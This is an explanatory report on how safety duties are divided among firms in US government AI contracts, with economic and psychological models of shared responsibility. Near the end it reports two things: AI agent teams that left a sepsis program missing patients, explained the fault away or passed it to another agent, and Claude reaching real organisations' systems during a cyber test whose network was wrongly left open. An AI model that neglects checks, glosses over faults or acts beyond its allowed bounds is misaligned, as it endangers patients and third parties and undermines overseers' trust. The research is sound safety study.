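# How responsibility for safety is divided among contractors in government-commissioned AI

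## How a government AI contract is layered

Governments mostly buy frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) instead of building it, and they buy it through chains of firms. A laboratory trains the model, a cloud company hosts it, another firm fits it into a military or intelligence system, and smaller companies supply testing, data and staff. Each firm takes on part of the duty to prevent harm. Contracts settle most of that division, and security rules and liability law settle the rest.

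The United States has the most public record of such chains, thanks to lawsuits, audits and freedom-of-information requests. The main buyer in that record is the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

### Prime contractors, tiers and privity

An agency that wants software to help its analysts search intelligence reports might sign a single contract with an integrator, a firm that combines parts from several suppliers into one working system. The integrator is the prime contractor because it holds the contract and answers to the agency for the whole job. The firms it hires, and the firms those firms hire, are subcontractors. Each step down the chain is a tier.

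| Party | Its job | Who hires it | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Sets the requirement and pays | – | Customer |
| Integrator | Builds the working system | Agency | Prime contractor |
| Laboratory | Supplies the model | Integrator | First-tier subcontractor |
| Testing firm | Checks the system before use | Integrator | First-tier subcontractor |
| Cloud host | Runs the model | Laboratory | Second-tier subcontractor |
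| Staffing agency | Supplies the testers | Testing firm | Second-tier subcontractor |

Suppose the cloud host leaves the analysts' queries on an unprotected server. The agency has no contract with the host, so it cannot sue the host for breach of contract. It can hold the integrator to the prime contract. The integrator can then pursue the laboratory, and the laboratory can pursue the host. Privity is the direct contractual relation that lets one party enforce terms against another, and a government normally has it only with the prime contractor.

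The usual remedy is the flow-down clause, a term of the government contract that the prime contractor must repeat in its subcontracts. If the agency wants to be told of every data breach within three days, it writes that duty into the prime contract and requires the integrator to copy it into the contracts below. The clause does not create privity between the agency and the subcontractors. The host owes the reporting duty to the laboratory that hired it, and has no such duty if the laboratory left the clause out of their contract.

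Terms can also pass up the chain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attaches a usage policy to them, and the firms that supplied Claude to the Defense Department through their platforms had agreed to a version of that policy, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department later asked Anthropic for a clause that would let the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes.

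Real chains are less tidy than the table because one company can fill several roles. In 2022 the Department gave Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub 2026). The same cloud company can therefore be a prime contractor for computing and a subcontractor for the AI system that runs on it. Palantir, a data analytics company that is also a large integrator, supplies key components to the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI, which hold military contracts of their own.

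### Three ways of buying

Most federal purchases fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook of standard procedures and clauses. An ordinary contract under it gives the buyer the most protections. Statutes require competition. When competition is weak and the sum is large, the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 requires the contractor to provide cost and pricing data and certify that they are accurate. The government can recover money if the data prove wrong. A disputes clause requires the contractor to keep working while the two sides argue over a claim. Officials also record each contractor's performance at least once a year and consult the record when awarding new contracts.

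These last two protections give the government a hold over suppliers that few commercial customers have. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* discusses Project Maven, a military programme for which Google built software to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to cancel the work, but Google carried on and did not seek a follow-on contract. According to Trope, this was because stopping early, if the contract fell under the Regulation, would probably have put Google in breach and would have damaged its performance record.

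A commercial-item purchase is still a contract under the Regulation, so the duty to keep working applies. The main protection the government gives up is certified cost data, on the reasoning that a firm selling to the general public already faces market prices. But in the 1990s Congress widened the definition of a commercial item to include military technology "of a type" that the public or businesses use. Toh and Ayoub report that the Department has applied this exemption to licences for the Maven Smart System, the Palantir product that grew out of Project Maven and now helps commanders combine battlefield data and pick targets. They object that commercial prices are a poor guide because the military version has features rare in the commercial market, such as the handling of classified information. They also point to the defence contractor Honeywell, which doubled the price of a helicopter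 engine after the engine gained commercial status.

Certified data were already a safeguard on fewer and fewer contracts. Congress has raised the threshold for requiring them from $100,000 per contract to $10 million and has exempted "nontraditional" defence contractors, roughly those that do not usually sell to the military. Critics of the requirement say the paperwork delays contracts and keeps new firms out. The data concern money, not safety, but providing them is one of the few times a contractor routinely has to show the government how it works inside.

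An other transaction agreement lies outside the Regulation. Congress first allowed the Defense Department's research agency to use such agreements in 1989, and later extended them to the whole Department and to prototypes and production. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes negotiators writing from scratch the terms they judge necessary. Requirements for competition and certified cost data do not apply, and firms have more room to keep the intellectual property in what the government pays them to develop. The standard clauses also do not apply by default, so their duties reach the laboratory's cloud host only if someone negotiated them.

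To use such an agreement for a prototype, the Department must meet at least one of four conditions:

- a nontraditional contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- industry shares the cost in a specified way;
- a senior procurement official approves the agreement because of exceptional circumstances.

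The first condition is easier to meet than it sounds, since GAO's list of nontraditional contractors includes Microsoft. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the Department can give the same firm the production work without a new competition.

The argument for these agreements is that they attract companies that would otherwise stay away. Firms told GAO that delays, special accounting systems and disputes over intellectual property made the Department an unattractive customer. The argument against them is that they reduce accountability, and the Department's own officials seem to partly agree. GAO examined 18 weapon systems that began under prototype agreements and found plans to switch ten of them to standard contracts for production. Officials said standard contracts let them see contractors' costs more clearly.

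Spending through other transactions has nevertheless grown, from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to Toh and Ayoub, citing GAO. Most of the increase came by 2021, when the total reached nearly $17 billion. Spending may grow further because the Secretary of Defense made other transactions a default for software in March 2025.

About half of the prototype money from 2021 to 2024 passed through consortia, groups of firms whose management organisation receives the government's money and distributes it to members. This adds a layer between the agency and whoever does the work, and makes the statistics less clear. Toh and Ayoub write that most of the money has gone to the big traditional defence firms. They may be right, but GAO found that the Department lacks aggregated data on how much nontraditional contractors take part.

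### The prototype agreements of 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI's award had become public a month earlier. All four are other transaction agreements for prototypes. Each laboratory deals directly with the Department, so it is the prime contractor in its agreement.

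The ceiling is a poor guide to how much money the government has committed. The Department committed just under $2 million when it made the OpenAI award, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The procurement database HigherGov still lists a potential value of $1,999,999 for the agreement, after an extension to June 2027. *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* (Poulson) reports that OpenAI earned more from a $3.5 million agreement with that command, and that the government's main public spending website leaves out other transactions. The gap between ceilings and committed money matters for any rule that depends on contract size. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill that would place reporting duties on AI contractors with deals worth $100 million or more. All four laboratories meet that threshold if ceilings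 count, but OpenAI's prototype agreement falls far short if only committed money does.

OpenAI spoke publicly of better health care for service members, easier access to acquisition data and cyber defence, but the contracts cover more than that. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". They also agreed to brief the Department on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on its AI strategy, and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The Department in turn could give them test data and briefings on its missions and the threats it faces.

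One item bears directly on safety because it called for the laboratories to run risk-forecasting exercises for the Department, predicting what dangers their own future models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the Department should rely on independent assessments. She has a point about the incentive, but it is hard to see who else could forecast the abilities of an unreleased model without the laboratory's help. An agency could ask for both the laboratory's forecast and an independent assessment.

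### The classified-network agreements of 2026

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks, and it added Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI (Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). Anthropic is not on the list, after a dispute with the Department over limits on use. The companies promised resources to deploy their products in two classified environments, which the Department calls Impact Levels 6 and 7.

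The Department did not give the value or legal form of these agreements in its announcement. The form is partly known for OpenAI, which signed an amendment to its 2025 prototype agreement on 27 February 2026. The Intercept found that the amendment extends the work to classified networks and provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military commands. The other companies may have signed something similar, but their documents were not yet public when The Intercept reported in September.

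Of the eight companies, some train models, some mainly rent out computing, and NVIDIA is best known for chips. In the simple chain above, they would sit on separate tiers under one integrator. Here the Department has its own agreement with each company, which gives it privity with all of them and may leave it to do the integrator's job, including the duty to check that the parts are safe in combination. The announcement did not name a single firm responsible for the whole system.

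### One model, two routes

The Defense Department has obtained Claude both through other contractors and directly from Anthropic. U.S. defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, which Toh and Ayoub identify as Palantir and Amazon. Anthropic did not sign its first direct agreement with the CDAO until July 2025, according to its complaint against the government, published as *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation* (2026). In March 2026 the military was still using Claude primarily through a partner's platform, the Maven Smart System, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*.

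So the same family of models came with two sets of obligations. If Claude had failed under the direct agreement, the Department would have had a contractual claim against Anthropic. If it had failed inside Maven, the Department's claim would normally have been against Palantir, which would have had to rely on its own contract with Anthropic.

When the Department decided to drop Anthropic in February 2026, ending their direct agreement would not have removed Claude from Maven, because Palantir supplied it. The Secretary of Defense instead barred every defence contractor from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court ruled in August that the ban and related measures were unlawful, but confirmed that the Department may choose its AI vendors. A second case was still pending in September. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that the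 Department had by then moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, and had moved the Palantir work months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also called it a mistake to have relied on a single model.

### Three degrees of state involvement

The government's share of the safety work also depends on how much it shapes the model. It shapes the model least when an agency buys access to a product that the laboratory designed for general use. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing office, arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each (GSA, 2025). The Department's internal portal, GenAI.mil, offers general-purpose models to its staff. It had Google's Gemini first, and added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini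 in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

A government can also commission a special version. Anthropic built Claude Gov in response to feedback from national security agencies, and it refuses fewer of the kinds of requests their work involves. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the U.S. public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with outside partners and the government to fix the problem.

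OpenAI's contract documents contain a more disputed example. One version of the contract lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security and defines them as having "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but later withdrew the confirmation. The amendment of 27 February keeps the heading about Mission Models, but the government has redacted the text beneath it. There is good evidence that the Department wanted a tailored model, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI finally agreed to deliver.

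A government would be most involved in a state-sponsored project, where it commissions, funds and directs the building of a frontier model, regardless of who employs the staff. No American project of this kind is publicly known as of December 2026. The agreements of 2025 and 2026 adapt and deploy models that companies had already decided to build, and $2 million would cover little of the cost of training a new one. Before the Department broke with Anthropic, the Secretary of Defense threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to obtain Claude without the company's restrictions. That would still not have been a state-sponsored project, because Anthropic had designed and trained the model.

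## Why safety duties weaken when several firms share them

When several firms share a safety duty, they can provide less protection than a single firm would. Psychology, political theory, philosophy and economics each have a name for one way this happens. The four ideas are easy to confuse but call for different remedies. For example, naming the firm that must act will not help if that firm finds the work too expensive, and a larger fine will not prevent a fault nobody could have foreseen.

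### Four ways a shared duty can fail

Diffusion of responsibility means that each party feels less duty, or has less incentive, to act when several could. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané introduced the idea in 1968 with an experiment in which students heard, over an intercom, what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Every student who believed they were the only listener eventually went for help. Among those who believed four others were also listening, 62% did.

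The problem of many hands concerns blame after the event. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in a 1980 article on public officials. So many people contribute to a government decision, Thompson wrote, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. He still wanted to judge each official by what that person contributed and could have known, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

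The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. In his view, people can be held responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A machine that changes its own rules through experience may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and Matthias concluded that blaming either of them would then be unfair. One reply is that whoever chose to deploy an unpredictable machine can be held responsible for that choice.

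When people share the proceeds of joint work and nobody can observe how hard each of them worked, each has a reason to do too little. This economic idea, called moral hazard in teams, comes from Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981, published in 1982).

In the earlier example, an integrator, a laboratory, a testing firm and a cloud host supply a search tool to an intelligence agency. If the tool started showing analysts reports they aren't cleared to read, the leak could have happened in four ways, each of which fits only one of the ideas.

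| Idea | How the leak comes about | Why the other ideas do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Engineers at three firms notice the leak. A report would take five minutes, but each assumes that someone else has sent one. | Silence saved nobody any real money, and it is plain who kept quiet. |
| Many hands | The laboratory leaves a setting on its default, the integrator misreads the manual, and the agency's specification is vague. The leak needs all three slips, and each is minor. | Nobody saw the leak and waited, and nobody cut costs. |
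| Responsibility gap | One firm builds, tests and runs the whole tool with care. The model keeps learning from its users and starts to leak in a way nobody could have predicted. | With only one firm, there was no shared duty. |
| Moral hazard in teams | Each firm has its own security task and knows that no other firm will do it. All of them skimp, because each would bear only part of the loss and the agency cannot see the work. | Nobody was waiting for anyone else, and a later investigation shows what each firm failed to do. |

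The responsibility gap can arise with a single firm, but dividing the work may widen it. The laboratory knows how it trained the model and the integrator knows how analysts use it, so each may be unable to predict a failure that they could have predicted together.

### A precaution that no firm will buy

Suppose the four firms share the cost of any accident equally. One of them could spend $30,000 on a precaution that prevents $100,000 of expected harm, for example by cutting the chance of a $10 million loss by one percentage point. The group would gain $70,000. But the firm would pay the full $30,000 and receive only a quarter of the benefit, $25,000, so it declines. If all four firms face the same choice about their own work, the group forgoes $280,000 in net savings.

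No way of dividing the harm among four firms would lead all of them to buy their precautions. A firm gains from buying its precaution only if it bears more than 30% of the harm, and four such shares would total more than 120%. Three firms with equal shares would each bear about 33%, so all three would buy the precaution.

Holmström's result is more general because it covers effort that can vary by small amounts. The last dollar worth spending on safety prevents just over a dollar of harm, so a firm will spend it only if it bears almost all of the harm. Two firms cannot both bear almost all of it if their losses must add up to the total harm, so any team of two or more will leave some worthwhile effort undone.

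If the firms' payments always add up to the joint result, no payment rule can make every firm choose the best level of effort, even one that includes a bonus with a sudden cut-off. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of teaching notes on Holmström's article, proves this. Suppose one firm slacks off a little. The joint result drops, but nobody can tell which firm caused the drop, so every firm's pay has to fall by enough to deter that firm from slacking. If four firms would gain about the same from slacking, total pay has to fall by about four times one firm's gain. Near the best level of effort, though, the joint result falls by only about one firm's gain, and total pay cannot fall by more than the result does.

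Payment rules can give every firm enough reason to take precautions if they allow money to leave the team. If each of the four firms owes the full $100,000 for every $100,000 of harm, and the government receives whatever exceeds the victims' losses, each firm compares a $30,000 precaution with a $100,000 liability and buys the precaution. Border's example uses a bonus instead. Each member receives a fixed sum, larger than the cost of its effort, if the joint result reaches the target, and nobody receives anything if it falls short.

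In Holmström's account, such a scheme is run by a principal, an outsider who controls the payments. A government customer could do this by withholding a payment from every firm when the finished system fails a safety test. Without direct contracts with the subcontractors, though, it would depend on the prime contractor to pass the loss down to them.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that group penalties do not generally work when team members dislike risk. A careful firm could lose its bonus because of another firm's mistake, and it would presumably charge more to accept that risk. The threat also means little to a firm too small to pay the penalty, and the same problem arises with large accidents. Whoever collects the penalty gains from a failed test, so the firms would want someone else to judge the result.

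This problem arises only when the agency cannot see how much effort each firm puts into safety. If the agency can check whether a firm has taken the $30,000 precaution, it can write the precaution into the contract and pay for it, which is a strong argument for audit rights.

### Waiting for someone else to report

Sometimes only one firm needs to act, as when any of several firms could report a fault. Diekmann (1985) modeled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* and connected it with Darley and Latané's work. Suppose n firms know of the fault. Reporting costs a firm c, in staff time and perhaps in an annoyed customer. If nobody reports, every firm loses L, which is more than c. The firms decide simultaneously, without consulting each other.

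The game has stable outcomes in which one particular firm reports and the rest stay silent, but identical firms that cannot talk have no way to settle which firm that is. There is one stable outcome that treats them all alike, and in it each firm stays silent with some probability q:

1. A firm that reports pays c for certain.
2. A firm that stays silent loses L only if the other n−1 firms are silent too. The chance of that is q^(n−1), so its expected loss is L × q^(n−1).
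3. A firm will leave the choice to chance only if both options cost the same. So c = L × q^(n−1), which gives q = (c/L)^(1/(n−1)).
4. Nobody reports if all n firms are silent, which happens with probability q^n = (c/L)^(n/(n−1)).

If reporting costs a tenth of what universal silence would cost each firm, the numbers are:

| Firms that know | Chance that a given firm stays silent | Chance that nobody reports |
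|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |

A firm that knew it was the only one aware of a fault would always report it. As more firms learn of the fault, each becomes less likely to report it, and the extra potential reporters do not make up for this. The chance that no firm reports the fault therefore rises towards 10%.

In laboratory experiments, large groups have produced a volunteer more often than theory predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer, when theory predicted they would be more likely to. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people play the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received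 €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. Of the groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. Every group of 15 or more had one, although theory predicted that about half of those groups would fail at the lower cost and almost four-fifths at the higher. There were only two groups of 39 and two of about 100, so the evidence for the largest groups is limited.

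When several firms could report a breach, delay may be a bigger worry than silence. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to volunteer. About 84% of the groups found a volunteer, but around two-thirds of those did so only in the last moments. A contractor could similarly lose days waiting to see whether another firm will report a breach.

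Research on emergencies shows the same difference between individuals and groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 estimates from experiments with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average, a small to moderate effect, and by less when the situation was dangerous. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with a companion. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. One explanation is that obvious danger leaves less doubt that help is needed.

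Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, studied security-camera footage of 219 real conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. In nine out of ten, at least one bystander did something to help, and help was more likely when more people were present. Because the study is observational, it cannot show that the extra bystanders caused the extra help. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* adds that the cameras were in nightlife districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking.

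The camera footage and the experiments are compatible, because a victim can still be likely to get help when each bystander is less likely to help than they would be alone. If five bystanders each help 62% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that none of them helps is below 1%.

That reassurance applies to contractors for some duties but not others. If one report is enough, a larger chain of firms may be safer even though each firm is less likely to report. But if every firm has to secure its own servers, one firm's failure is enough to cause a breach. If five firms each secure their servers 62% of the time, independently of one another, all five will be secure only 9% of the time. A software fault is also less obvious than a street fight, so contractors probably behave more like the participants who saw the small man.

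Unlike strangers in the street, firms can agree in advance who will act. If a contract names one firm to report faults, the others can rely on it to do so. Diekmann likewise found that theory gives a definite answer about how to play the volunteer's dilemma only when the players can communicate freely. The named firm still has to learn of a fault before it can report it, so the others need a duty to tell it what they see.

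### When more checks help

Another common response to a safety problem is to add a check. Suppose three firms test a model for a dangerous flaw, and each misses it 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* includes a passage in which the political scientist Jonathan Bendor uses the same calculation for a car with three separate brake circuits.

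A shared fault could defeat all three checks at once, for example if the laboratory gave every tester the same faulty test data. If the chance of such a fault is 2%, the chance that all three miss the flaw becomes 2% plus 0.1% of the remaining 98%, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high as without it. A fourth tester using the same data would lower this only to 2.01%, while halving the chance of the shared fault would lower it to 1.1%. The money for a fourth tester would therefore be better spent on separate test data.

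*On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) notes that adding a backup part generally makes failure less likely, even though backup parts often face the same stresses and so rarely fail independently.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a stronger claim. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials rushed to put more guards around American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. His argument has three premises:

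1. **An extra guard can bring an extra shared fault.** Sagan compares guards with aircraft engines. Another engine may keep the plane flying if the rest fail, but it may also catch fire and destroy the plane, and Boeing used this kind of calculation in settling on two engines for the 777. In a guard force the equivalent of the fire is an insider who helps the attackers, and each recruit adds to the chance of having one.
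2. **Guards know about each other.** A spare engine does not slacken because another engine is running. A guard may, in the belief that colleagues will make up for it. Sagan calls this social shirking, and it is diffusion of responsibility under another name.
3. **People who feel safer take more risks.** Managers may use up the added protection by running the site harder or taking on more dangerous work.

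If these losses together exceed what the extra guard contributes, security falls.

Sagan's main example of the risk-taking premise involves a contractor. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because cold weather had stiffened two rubber seals, called O-rings, in a booster rocket made by Morton Thiokol. The night before the launch, four senior Thiokol managers supported a delay, but all four changed their minds after a NASA official told them that the second ring would hold if the first one leaked. The cold had weakened both rings, so the backup had the same fault as the first. Other scholars explain the decision differently. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, for example, blames an engineering culture in which growing risks had come to seem normal.

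In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the interaction designer Norman (2004) gives NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of shirking. More than 100 people took part in reviews, but the spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that the reviewers missed the error partly because there were so many of them. This is plausible, but nobody repeated the review with fewer people to test it.

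Sagan showed that extra guards can reduce security, and left open how often they do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply from a nuclear security researcher, points out that there were no public data on how much guards shirk and that the answer depends heavily on what one assumes. In Sagan's model a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried letting each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by 15%, or by 5%, of its current level. An attack succeeds only if every guard fails, which gives these figures for the whole force:

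| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Minus 15% each | Minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version implies that six guards protect a site no better than none. Bunn finds that hard to believe, since experienced people use large guard forces all over the world. He adds that guards might become more effective in larger numbers. Some American guards said they would run from an attack because they felt outgunned, and a bigger force might stand and fight. With more guards, a site can also require two people to be present for any critical task, which makes it harder for an insider to do harm.

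Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's three premises into a computer simulation in which officials keep hiring guards until the site seems secure. Neither shirking nor overconfidence alone made the site less secure, though shirking wasted money. Security fell when the guard force grew too large for its managers to supervise and infiltrators got in, and shirking then made the fall worse. The problem went away when supervision grew with the force. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that guards never drop below 55% effectiveness. By contrast, *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short theoretical note on Sagan's article, shows that shirking alone can make a system with more backups less reliable.

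This work suggests that a second testing firm is worth having if it uses its own data and methods, cannot rely on the first firm's results, and is supervised. The buyer must also not treat the second test as a reason to release the system earlier. Bunn proposed using the mock attacks staged at nuclear sites to measure how the size of a guard force affects its performance. An agency could similarly plant known flaws in a system and count how many its testers find, with and without a second firm.

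### Injuries among subcontracted workers

Most of the evidence so far concerns individuals, but research on workplace injuries provides some of the closest field evidence on firms bound by contract. *The Global Expansion of Precarious Employment, Work Disorganization, and Consequences for Occupational Health* (Quinlan, Mayhew and Bohle, 2001) reviewed 93 studies of insecure work, including outsourcing, temporary jobs and jobs in firms that were cutting staff. In 76 of the studies, such work was associated with worse health and safety, on measures such as injuries, exposure to hazards or knowledge of safety rules.

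Quinlan and colleagues have offered several explanations. Subcontractors who compete on price and are paid by the job have a reason to cut corners on safety. When several employers share a site, they lose track of who should train the workers and warn them of dangers. Inspectors struggle to enforce rules written for a single employer. The first explanation resembles Holmström's problem and the second resembles diffusion of responsibility, but both could occur even if no firm relied on another to act.

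A count of studies does not measure how large the effect is. Firms also tend to contract out their most dangerous jobs, which would raise injury rates among subcontractors even if contracting itself did no harm. Worker injuries are visible and frequent enough to count, whereas a serious failure of a military AI system might happen only once. Price pressure and confusion about who does what probably apply to military AI too, since neither depends on the kind of work.

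### Teams of AI agents

AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) allow controlled experiments that would be impossible with firms. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of agents could behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) later used five of Anthropic's Claude models to look for the cause and possible remedies in *Aligning AI Teams*. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

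In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent split it among eight programmer agents that could not message one another. The researchers ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

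With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to trade page views against misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A buyer therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

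Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did and were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. Agents that did discover this were less likely to fix it, and some explained the problem away or left it to another agent. Statistically, these differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which may have been due to chance. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis result but a weak one for the news result. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so the percentages do not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

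The remedies gave mixed results. Reviews by other programmers, the manager or separate agents did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably work either. The table shows how much safer other arrangements were than the ordinary team, averaged over the five models.

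| Arrangement | Sepsis task (points) | News task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a safety lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. The specification was a document the manager wrote before dividing up the work. It hardly affected how often agents tested the program or found problems, but it seems to have helped by making each agent more cautious. Using both was the most reliable remedy on both tasks, although it did not fully close the gap for every model on the news task.

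These agents were copies of one model, with no profits to protect and no contracts to enforce. Firms might do better, because the risk of lawsuits or lost customers gives them a reason to care about the final result. They might also do worse, because a subcontractor that notices a problem outside its task may have no right to work on another firm's system and no prospect of being paid for it, whereas an agent that ignored such a problem was only reading its instructions narrowly.

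With that caution, the results are discouraging for a common contracting practice, the flow-down clause that puts the same general safety duty on every tier. Such a clause resembles the instruction that made every programmer responsible, although it also carries the threat of a claim for breach, which the agents did not face.

The safety lead in the experiment could inspect and alter everyone's work. An integrator would need the same powers to fill that role, and it has them over a second-tier subcontractor only if the contracts in between grant them. In a third set of tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues had teams write consulting proposals, some of them for clients with unethical aims. They tested an independent ethics lead with authority over the team from outside its chain of delegation. With Claude Opus 4.1, the model that showed the clearest gap on these tasks, teams with such a lead scored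 higher on ethics than a single agent did. In a government chain, the nearest equivalent would be a safety firm that the agency hires directly, with rights over the other firms' work written into their contracts.

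## When each firm assumes the other has checked

The question of who should report a fault arises only once someone has noticed it, and sometimes nobody has. An interface failure is the loss of a safeguard that two firms rely on but neither has verified. This can happen even when both firms are careful and willing to spend money on safety, because each assumes the other has made sure the safeguard works.

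### Three kinds of interface failure

Suppose the search tool from the earlier example has to delete analysts' queries after 30 days. The laboratory and the cloud host both think it does, but the old queries are still on the server. This could have happened in three ways.

| The duty to delete | What the contracts require | Why the queries are still there | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has it | Nothing about deletion | The laboratory thinks the host deletes them, and the host thinks the laboratory does | Give the duty to one firm |
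| Two firms have it | Both must make sure of deletion | Each relies on the other | Name one firm to delete and the other to check |
| One firm has it but does not perform it | The host must delete | The host's deletion program broke in March, and nobody looked | Inspect the server |

Better drafting would help where the contracts omit the duty or assign it to both firms, but not with the broken program, because the host's contract was already clear.

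Doing a job and checking it are separate duties, so both can fail in the same incident. The people involved may also not know who had which duty. An inquiry into a bombing at Bagram airfield in Afghanistan, for example, found confusion over who supervised a worker.

### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can carry out cyberattacks. Outside firms, including the startup Irregular, build some of these tests and help run them. In a typical exercise, Claude has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic switches off the safeguards that normally block such activity, because they would hide what the model can do. The exercise is therefore safe only if the model cannot get out of the simulated network.

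Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact the connection was open, and in a few runs Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. These were a laboratory's own tests and not work for a government, but a government chain that includes a laboratory and a testing firm would depend on the same kind of arrangement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the company's two later reports give this sequence:

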